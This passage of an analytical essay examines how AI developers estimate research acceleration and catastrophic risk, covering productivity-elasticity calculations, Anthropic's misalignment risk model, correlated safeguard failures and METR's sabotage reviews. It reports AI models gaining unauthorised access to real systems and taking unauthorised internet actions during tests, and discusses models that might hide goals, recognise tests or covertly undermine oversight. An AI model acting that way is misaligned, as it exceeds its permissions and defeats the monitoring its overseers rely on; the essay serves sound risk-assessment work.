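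Real researchers can do better than this, since they can use the time they save to design more informative experiments or spot bad ones early. It is unclear how much better they can do. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive.

### The elasticity behind the fortyfold remark

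If a single elasticity *a* covers the whole conversion from staff productivity to overall progress, then

progress multiplier = uplift^*a*

and Anthropic's remark is enough to work out *a*. For an uplift of 40 to give a multiplier of two, *a* has to be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift then gives a multiplier of 1.3. (These values are arithmetic from Anthropic's statements. The company has published none of them.) "Roughly" ten times leaves some room, but not much. If the true factor were anywhere between five and 20, *a* would be between 0.16 and 0.23.

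The switching value at a fourfold uplift is an elasticity of 0.5, because the square root of four is two. An elasticity of 0.19 is well below that, so if Anthropic's estimate was right, the conclusion held.

The choice of functional form affects the result more than the vagueness of "roughly" does. A CES function with *σ* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.51 also gives a multiplier of two at an uplift of 40. But at an uplift of four it gives 1.62 instead of 1.3, and it never exceeds 2.05, however large the uplift. Anthropic's two statements are therefore compatible with a multiplier of either 1.3 or 1.6 at the company, and a reviewer would need the formula to know which is right.

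### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had put the April jump in capability down to pretraining, thought the fortyfold figure much too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he sets out his own conversion. He guesses that algorithmic research follows a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. He also guesses that better algorithms produce two-thirds of AI progress, with the remaining third coming from larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge. So

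progress multiplier = ⅔ × uplift^0.55 + ⅓

A fourfold uplift in staff productivity multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.75, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 5.3. Fitting the single-elasticity formula to his 1.75 figure gives an *a* of 0.40 and a required uplift of 5.6 for doubling. As he understands it, the AI Futures Project's model would require an uplift of about eight.

| Basis | *a* | Multiplier at 4× uplift | Multiplier at 1.55× uplift | Uplift that doubles progress |
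|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fortyfold remark | 0.19 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 40 |
| AI Futures Project's model, by Greenblatt's account | 0.33 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 8 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 0.40 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 5.6 |
| Switching value at 4× uplift | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 4 |

Greenblatt is unsure of his exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At a fourfold uplift, his formula gives a multiplier of 1.34 with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.09 with an exponent of 0.7, and the multiplier reaches 2 at an exponent of 0.66. So someone who accepts both the poll and Greenblatt's range can't rule out that Anthropic had already doubled its pace in April. Even with an exponent of 0.3, a 21-fold uplift would double progress, and that is about half the uplift that Anthropic's remark requires.

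His other objection is to the fourfold figure itself. "Productivity uplift" can mean several things, and Greenblatt's formula requires a demanding definition, which he calls serial labour acceleration. This is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding, for the speedup to be worth as much to the company as having AI. Growing the workforce by the same factor would be worth much less, because ten people can't do in one day what one person does in ten days. METR's survey used another measure, asking how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI.

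Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift from Mythos Preview was 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic staff's estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4. At 1.55, his formula gives a progress multiplier of 1.18. A multiplier of two would require an *a* of 1.58, meaning that progress rises faster than the researchers' own output, which nobody in this dispute believes. If he is right, the poll overstated the uplift, and Anthropic's conclusion holds without a low elasticity.

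If *a* is 0.19 and the uplift is four, productivity needs more than three further doublings before progress doubles, compared with fewer than two if *a* is 0.40 and the uplift is 1.55. Both versions put Anthropic below the threshold in April, but the second leaves much less warning.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives similar figures, with an uplift of about 1.6 and a multiplier of about 1.2. He takes the uplift from Greenblatt and says the AI Futures Project team told him their estimate was similar. These people read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Todd also makes one argument of his own, based on the earlier Opus 4.6. The model had a 50% success rate on 14-hour tasks but reached 80% only on one-hour tasks, so he thinks it could automate less than half of a researcher's work and so less than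 double the researcher's output.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to disclose its survey question, state its own view of the uplift, and either publish its conversion model or let a third party review it privately. Anthropic soon met part of this request by giving more detail about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It had not done the same for the elasticity by July, when a METR researcher found that its method for the multiplier was still not public.

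By August Anthropic evidently had other figures, from which METR derived its factor of 1.97. Reaching that factor would take a 37-fold uplift in staff productivity at April's elasticity of 0.19, or a 5.4-fold uplift at 0.40. The 1.97 may not measure the same thing as April's multiplier. If it does, Anthropic has either dropped the April elasticity or seen staff productivity rise ninefold in a few months, and the first seems far more likely.

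### An estimate from lines of code

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tries to estimate the uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. He starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The note gives his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else. If *c* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing but code, then

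uplift = 8^*c*

He sets *c* at a half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and gets 2.83.

He then finds that the uplift changes very little whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements (*σ* = 0.5), researchers would shift time from coding to whatever held them up, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI made coding 23 times faster while coding shrank to 17% of the day. The uplift is then 2.75. If they are substitutes (*σ* = 2), researchers would shift time into coding until it took up 83% of the day, and the same rise needs a speed-up of only 4.8. The uplift is then 2.91. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise is impossible if code is useless without a matching amount of other work (*σ* = 0), because code output could then at most have doubled. The uplift is this stable partly by luck, because it is least sensitive to *σ*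 when code rises by a factor of about *e*², or 7.4, which is close to eight.

Kwa's estimate is sensitive to the coding share, which he fixes at 0.5 throughout, though he says a fuller analysis should vary it. A share of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.87, a share of exactly one-third gives 2, and a share of 0.7 gives 4.29. His main claim, that the uplift is probably above two, is robust to changes in the parameter he tested, but it fails if the coding share is one-third or less.

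He examines the value of a line of code more thoroughly. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing by 1.83 as well lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be producing things they would not have bothered to write by hand, or coding because it has become more fun. If AI code were 1.5 times as verbose and half of what remained were worthless, the eightfold rise would amount to a 2.7-fold rise in useful code, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.6, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

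Other factors raise the estimate. If AI speeds up the rest of a researcher's work by a factor of even 1.3, the simple estimate rises to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5, between Greenblatt's guess and the poll result.

To compare his uplift estimates with Anthropic's threshold, Kwa applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and concludes that progress would double at an uplift of about 3.5. But this calculation covers only algorithmic research, while Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities. Greenblatt's formula attributes the remaining third of progress to larger training runs, and including that third brings the required uplift back to 5.3. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then gives a progress multiplier of 1.5 instead of his 1.77, and his central estimate of 2.5 gives 1.44.

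Kwa would not find a figure like 1.77 reassuring anyway. AI companies' compute is tripling every year, which also speeds up research but doesn't count towards AI's contribution. If compute grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, by his estimate research would run 5.1 times faster with AI's own contribution still below a factor of two.

### When acceleration keeps itself going

Cunningham, who also works at METR, and his colleagues ask under what conditions each model would speed up work on the next enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. This differs slightly from the policy's question, because a company could double its pace once without meeting those conditions.

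Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities around the loop and ask whether the product is above one. In their calibration the loop has three links:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so it is 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold (*e*-fold) gain in efficiency.
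- The response of research effort to capability is the extra effort that one more index point is worth. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

For the loop to be self-sustaining, the missing link must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For comparison, they take the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and assume no uplift at the start and Anthropic's fourfold figure at the end. That is 9% per point, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Reaching the threshold would require about a twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

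The calculation is rough, as they say. The fourfold figure belongs to Mythos Preview, which scores above Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's version of the index, so the real gap is probably wider and the gain per point smaller. Labour is also only part of research effort, and accounting for that with Greenblatt's exponent reduces the 9% to 5%. But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper's list of evidence includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the authors assume, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

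An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. The authors think the effect of each point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their return to research may also explain part of the disagreement over the fortyfold figure. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed-up at the moment staff become more productive. It explicitly leaves out diminishing returns, which arise because researchers use up the easiest improvements first. He assumes that doubling labour and compute together doubles the pace. With a return to research of 1, this means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one twice as hard.

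If research effort jumps by a factor *m* at the start of a year and then keeps tripling annually, efficiency grows by a factor of 1 + 2*m* over the year instead of 3. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift in staff productivity makes *m* about 2.1, so efficiency grows 5.3-fold, which is 1.5 times the usual gain on a logarithmic scale. A third of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which the uplift doesn't change, so the year's total progress is about 1.3 times normal. Doubling the year's total progress requires an *m* of 7.3, or a 37-fold uplift.

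Both results are close to what Anthropic's remark implies. The company and Greenblatt may therefore roughly agree on the elasticity but differ on whether to measure the pace today or over a year. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, fits the yearly measure better, and the system card mentions diminishing returns. The match could still be a coincidence. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and with equal shares the required uplift rises from 37 to about 106. The calculation also assumes that the uplift jumps once and then stays constant, but better models keep arriving, and a rising uplift would offset some of the diminishing returns.

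### Data that would pin the elasticity down

Outsiders can estimate a few of the quantities in these models from public benchmarks, staff counts and chip sales. The rest are in the developers' own records.

| Quantity | What it would settle | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained per unit of training compute | The link from algorithms to capability | Outsiders, though training figures since 2024 are scarce |
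| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | The return to research | Outsiders roughly, developers well |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | The elasticity for each input | Developers |
| Time spent coding, before and after AI | Whether code and other work are substitutes | Developers |
| Length and usefulness of AI-written code | How far to discount the eightfold rise | Developers |

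Spending is the most convenient of these. If a company got more research out of its last dollar of salaries than its last dollar of compute, it would move money from chips to staff until the two were equal. At that point, the elasticity of research with respect to each input equals that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. Using a third as the labour exponent in Greenblatt's formula gives a progress multiplier of 1.39 at a fourfold uplift, and a required uplift of about 16. The method assumes that the company spends its money well, and it strictly applies only to small changes in labour, so it is less reliable for a fourfold change. Anthropic could still quickly replace the 2024 industry estimate with a figure from its own accounts.

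A developer could get better evidence from an experiment, by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This is expensive, but giving some teams more AI labour instead of more people would be cheaper.

The proposal that takes the least effort is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Their answers would give a rough elasticity and suggest the functional form. An answer of 1.4 times the progress from doubling the researchers implies an exponent of about 0.5. If the product of the first two answers roughly equals the third, the Cobb-Douglas formula fits fairly well. If the product is clearly smaller, as when each doubling gives 1.33 but both together give 2, labour and compute are complements, and progress from adding only one of them has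 a ceiling. These answers are opinions, with all the weaknesses of the staff polls, but managers have had to think about the trade-off because they decide how to divide people and chips between projects.

To estimate the uplift itself, Greenblatt would prefer to ask a few employees who understand exactly which kind of uplift they are estimating, rather than an unbiased sample who don't. Ideally, a third party would ask the questions. He would also like the views of named senior people. Kwa would be less uncertain about verbosity if Anthropic compared samples of AI-written and human-written code that do the same job.

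## Catastrophe estimates built from chains of claims

Anthropic's case that AI had not doubled its pace of progress relied on one unpublished elasticity. An estimate of catastrophic risk relies on many more such inputs, most of them about events nobody has seen. A modeller breaks the catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability or a verbal rating, and multiplies them. But the steps usually influence one another, and ignoring this can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more, even if each input looks reasonable.

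For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic built a risk model of this kind for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which the February report called sabotage. The risk model applies to two AI models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

### How the August model fits together

Anthropic defines a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes don't count, and a misaligned computation may leave no visible trace. Total risk, *R*, is the expected catastrophic harm from such computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It has three parts:

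*R* = *R* covered + *R* uncovered + *R* engineered

Covered risk comes from accidental misalignment that does harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as tampering with safety research or undermining decisions in a major government. Uncovered risk comes from accidental misalignment that does harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced deliberately. Anthropic examines only covered risk in depth. It argues in Claim 7 that the eight pathways are sufficient, and in Claim 8 that engineered risk is low.

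Covered risk has three parts of its own. Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The contribution of each kind is

*P* (probability that it occurs) × *H* (expected harm if it does) × *U* (share of that harm left unprevented)

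Anthropic gives the factors these levels:

| Kind of misalignment | *P* | *H* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, for *P* and *H* together (Claim 4) | | Low (Claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls these equations accounting identities. They hold for any risk, large or small, so they help locate a disagreement but are not evidence that this risk is small. Someone who worries about the misbehaviour Anthropic has already seen disputes the *H* in the first row, where the company argues that models misbehaved only to get an assigned task done. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one recent incident involving Mythos 5. If the worry is instead about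 hidden, far-reaching goals, the dispute is over the *P* in the second row. That *P* has to be very small for the risk to be low, because the harm has no stated limit and Anthropic claims only moderate success at preventing it.

Multiplying probabilities can also weaken the developer's case when a safety argument needs several steps to go right, because all of them together are less likely than any one. Part of Claim 5 is that a model causing harm inside the company would probably try more than once, that some attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors, and that staff would probably detect at least one and then probably contain the problem. If each of these four steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain holds only 41% of the time. For the chain to hold 90% of the time, each step has to be about 97% likely.

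Total risk also can't be smaller than any of the risks that add up to it. As thezvi points out, if engineered risk is "low", total risk can't be "very low".

### The claim that the others depend on

The table omits the assumption that the risk model depends on most. In Claim 1, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on. Its evidence is that the models do badly on tests of related skills, such as reasoning without leaving a readable record.

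Several later claims use Claim 1:

| Later claim | What it takes from Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 2. Harm from known misalignment is low | Anthropic would have seen signs of anything more sinister |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models could not have hidden it in use, nor the current ones in testing |
| 4. Harm from context-dependent misalignment is low | The same arguments, which Anthropic holds with less confidence |
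| 5. Harm is likely to be mitigated | Staff would detect at least one attempt |

According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation it lists for the analysis is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

All these claims infer that something is absent because no evidence of it has been found. That inference is sound if the evidence would have appeared had the thing been present. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is severely misaligned. If the model lacks strong covert capabilities, testing would expose the misalignment 95% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If the model has those capabilities, testing would expose the misalignment only 5% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.5%.

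Claim 1 also affects the last factor, *U*. Suppose safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm from a model without covert capabilities and 90% of the harm from a model with them. If Claim 1 is certainly true, *P* × *U* after a clean test is about 0.06%. If there was a 5% chance, before testing, that the claim is false, the figure is 0.52%, about nine times as high. Nine-tenths of that risk comes from the case in which Claim 1 fails. (All these inputs are made up, because Anthropic publishes none.)

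A modeller could allow for the 5% in each factor separately and still get the wrong answer. The average *P* would be about 1.0% and the average *U* about 14%, and their product is 0.15%, less than a third of the correct figure. For any two uncertain quantities,

average of *P* × *U* = (average of *P*) × (average of *U*) + covariance of *P* and *U*

The covariance is positive here because whatever makes misalignment hard to find also makes it hard to stop. thezvi raises the same problem with Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic's tests have missed it, so Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it. He objects to Claim 3 on similar grounds. Anthropic argues that models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermines its alignment assessment, but he thinks it undermines the assessment much more if the model is dangerous, which is the case the assessment is supposed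 to catch.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) had a simpler structure but the same weakness. Anthropic separately estimated the risk that the model would attempt something harmful and the risk that the attempt would succeed. It described its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it used tests of covert capabilities as evidence for both estimates, so an error in those tests would lower both.

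One of the checks on the August chapter also depends on Claim 1. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but said one part was more reassuring than the record supports, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. These criticisms are useful because Anthropic can check them and calls them fair, but the praise is weaker evidence because a model with strong covert capabilities might also have written it.

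### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, they fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. The remaining independent failures add only about 0.01 percentage points to that.

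| Share of each safeguard's failures with a common cause | All three fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |

If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the joint probability doubles. Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal this, because each fails 10% of the time in every row. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same failure rate would cut the joint probability tenfold in the first row, but would hardly change it in the last row if the common cause also disables the new safeguard.

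In 2026, Anthropic found that two of its safeguards had failed for the same reason. Since May 2025, it had deployed models with classifiers, separate AI systems that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned those classifiers off for traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The same setting turned off logging, so the traffic never reached the reviewers who might have noticed that the blocking was off. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access over those eleven months and generated about 133 million exchanges.

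Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

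That is fairly reassuring, but 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, and staff read only a random 30 (8%) of them. They found nothing concerning in those 30, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Anthropic says that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026, so the unread red-teaming transcripts are the most worth reading. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

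The February risk report gave this gap no probability because Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic corrected the February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. The misalignment chapter needs the same caution, since Claim 7 depends on the list of pathways being sufficient. thezvi argues that having an answer for eight listed dangers is little evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its answers with the list in view. It would be more convincing if someone else listed pathways after Anthropic had finalized its safeguards, and Anthropic then tested the safeguards against that list.

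### METR's two sabotage reviews

METR has twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage while disputing part of the argument. The first case was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In October 2025, METR accepted this estimate despite its objection about hidden motives, described earlier, mainly because Claude Opus 4 was not very capable.

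The claim of limited capability was fairly well supported. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Anthropic (2025) considered this strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable execution and evasion of detection, and weaker reassurance against others. Anthropic left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release so that the argument could apply to similar models, but concluded that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 and not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

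METR's second review, completed in March 2026, covered Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic's argument began with the claim that its training practices were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals. It then gave the results of an alignment assessment and reasons to think the model could not have undermined that assessment. METR again accepted that the risk was very low, relying partly on outside evidence that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its main disagreement was about how much the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment.

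This evidence is useful because Anthropic did not produce it, but it has the same limitation as the company's own tests. A lack of observed problems is strong evidence only if a misaligned model would have caused noticeable ones. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a model might in principle avoid doing anything noticeable for months after release, though it thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6. Evidence from public use also comes too late to inform the release decision, as it did in the automated-research case, and there is none for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release.

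Over these reports, the conclusion barely changed, but the argument for it shifted from what models can't do to what they wouldn't do or couldn't hide. By April, Mythos Preview could handle many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic wrote that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions in its risk pathways, so limited access could not rule out any of those pathways. The newer claims are harder to check, because a reviewer can test whether a model completes long tasks by giving it some, but testing whether it has hidden a motive is much more difficult.

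METR has since reviewed the August chapter as well. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working only from that report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete.

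### What "very low" rules out

Anthropic's ratings for this threat changed less than its description of the risk:

| Date | Most capable model covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
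| August 2026 | Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic considered the risk higher than before but kept the same label. In June, it noted that the general release of Fable 5 had opened new pathways to harm, but again kept the label. Anthropic has not published the boundaries between its risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold over those months.

People also read such words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of national estimates in the 1950s, once asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids some of this confusion by defining its terms as probability ranges, so "very unlikely" means below 10%. Anthropic could do the same, even with ranges a factor of ten wide. thezvi knows of no strict definition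 that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and expects any choice among them to depend partly on intuition. He would be inclined to call the current risk medium.

A verbal rating also can't be tested for calibration, since "very low" is consistent with any outcomes short of disaster. A numerical probability of catastrophe would help little by itself, because a catastrophe may never happen or may happen only once. But Anthropic could forecast the smaller events that its chain of claims depends on, such as the probability that it will discover another safeguard gap of more than a month within the next six months, or that staff will detect a planted test incident within a week. After several reports, a reviewer could compare those probabilities with what happened.

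Such forecasts would have been useful in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because someone had misconfigured a third-party test environment. In a fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

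The misalignment rating rose to "low" in August because of these incidents, although the models had been trying to complete assigned tasks and caused no catastrophe. The incidents add to the record of known misalignment in August's Claim 2. They also cast doubt on the detection step in Claim 5, because Anthropic found its three breaches only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. In April, the company had also learned from an outsider's tip that some contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview. The tip and the breaches are evidence of how quickly Anthropic notices trouble in general, though not direct evidence of whether it would notice deliberate sabotage.

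Anthropic nevertheless maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and said it had raised the rating because of greater uncertainty. The choice was contested within the company, according to the review by Mythos 5. A higher rating is the right response to this uncertainty, because when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong can contribute most of the risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about safety arguments for particle accelerators. Suppose the arguments imply a risk of 0.01% if they are sound, but there is a 5% chance that they are unsound and the risk is really 2%. The expected risk is then about 0.11%, or 11 times the figure the arguments support.

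### Absolute and marginal risk

A rating also depends on whether it measures absolute risk, which is all the risk that a developer's models pose, or marginal risk, which is what they add to a world where other developers' models exist anyway. Suppose that five developers' models each enable 20 serious attacks a year, and that if one developer withdrew its models, 90% of the attackers who used them would switch to a competitor's. Each developer's absolute risk is then 20 attacks a year, and its marginal risk is 2. All five can truthfully report their marginal risk, and those figures would add up to 10 attacks a year, although the models together enable 100.

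Marginal risk is the relevant figure when one developer decides alone whether to withdraw a model. Absolute risk matters more to a government that could regulate all five, or to a developer asking whether the industry is acting safely. Anthropic's August report covers both, which thezvi welcomes.

The marginal argument is also stronger for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker who loses access to one model can look for another. But if a model tampers with safety research inside Anthropic, the company can't assume that a rival's model would otherwise have done the same damage. Anthropic could still argue that a less careful developer would take its place at the frontier, but that argument would require a separate forecast of how competitors would behave.

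### Models that state their numbers

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, puts numbers in its models of AI-enabled cyber attacks. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each for a different kind of attack. In simplified form, each calculates

expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × harm per successful attack

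The researchers break each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the factors that determine expected harm. AI may bring in more attackers, let each attack more often, raise the chance of success or increase the damage. These effects multiply, so a 20% increase in each of the four would slightly more than double the expected harm (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

Some inputs come from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. Others come from language models playing the part of experts. Both the experts and the language models estimate the factors in the risk model based on an AI system's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of outcomes.

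SaferAI acknowledges that its estimates are highly uncertain. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly that uncertainty grows. Suppose each of the four factors has a 90% range from a third of the best estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the range for expected harm runs from a ninth of the best estimate to nine times it, so the top is 81 times the bottom. If the errors all have the same cause, such as experts reading too much into the same benchmark, the top is 6,561 times the bottom. Simulated experts make shared errors more likely, because several instances of one language model have the same training and may make the same mistake. (The ranges are illustrative, not SaferAI's.)

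Even results that wide are more useful to a reviewer than a rating of "low", because an expert who disagrees can say which factor is wrong and by how much, and anyone can recalculate the result. A reviewer can also use the sensitivity methods described earlier to find which estimate most needs better data. The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is often more certain than either total, because errors that affect both cancel out. Cyber attacks are also common enough for researchers to compare some inputs with incident records. Misalignment has no such record of catastrophes, so a numerical version of Anthropic's model would rely much more on judgement, but it would still show how much the conclusion depends on Claim 1.

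### The Lewis review of reactor risk

Nuclear engineers argued over estimates of this kind in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a reactor accident study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used event trees to trace how an initial fault could spread through a plant and fault trees to trace how each safety system could fail, then multiplied the probabilities. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the uncertainty in accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction.

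Critics disputed the figures, and the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The data were thin, the statistical methods were sometimes poor, and the treatment of human behaviour and common-cause failures was weak. The group also criticised the executive summary for making the risks seem more certain and more acceptable than the full study justified.

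One disputed method dealt with safeguards that might fail together. Rasmussen's team took the probability that all of them fail under complete independence as a lower bound and under complete dependence as an upper bound, then used the geometric mean. For the three safeguards above, the bounds are 0.1% and 10%, so the estimate is 1%. If half the failures share a cause, the probability is 5%, five times that estimate. The method is a compromise between two assumptions and uses no evidence about the actual plant.

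WASH-1400 had published its error bounds and its method for calculating them, so Lewis's group could show that the bounds were too narrow. The group still thought that event trees and fault trees were sound tools, and recommended that regulators use them more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

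Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for only a few hundred reactor-years. At the originally estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within 400 is about 2%. At five times that rate, it is about 10%, so the accident was modest evidence that the original estimate was too low. The accident began with a minor fault, after which a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk, and Lewis's group had complained that regulators were not giving them enough priority.

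## Whether a model can be tuned to a preferred conclusion

Lewis's group criticised the reactor study's methods but called it a conscientious and honest effort. A reviewer of an AI risk report has to consider motives too, because the company that builds the risk model also profits from some of its possible conclusions. Tuning means choosing among model specifications, knowingly or not, by the conclusions they produce. A tuned conclusion may still be true, but the model supports it less strongly than it appears to.

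### Fraud, motivated selection and honest choice

An analyst commits fraud by reporting something she knows to be false, such as an invented score or a claim to have run one analysis when she ran ten. Motivated selection doesn't require a false statement. The analyst tries several defensible analyses, finds reasons to prefer the one that gives the answer she wants, and may sincerely believe those reasons. An honest analyst also has to choose among several analyses, but she would have chosen the same one for the same reasons if it had given the opposite answer.

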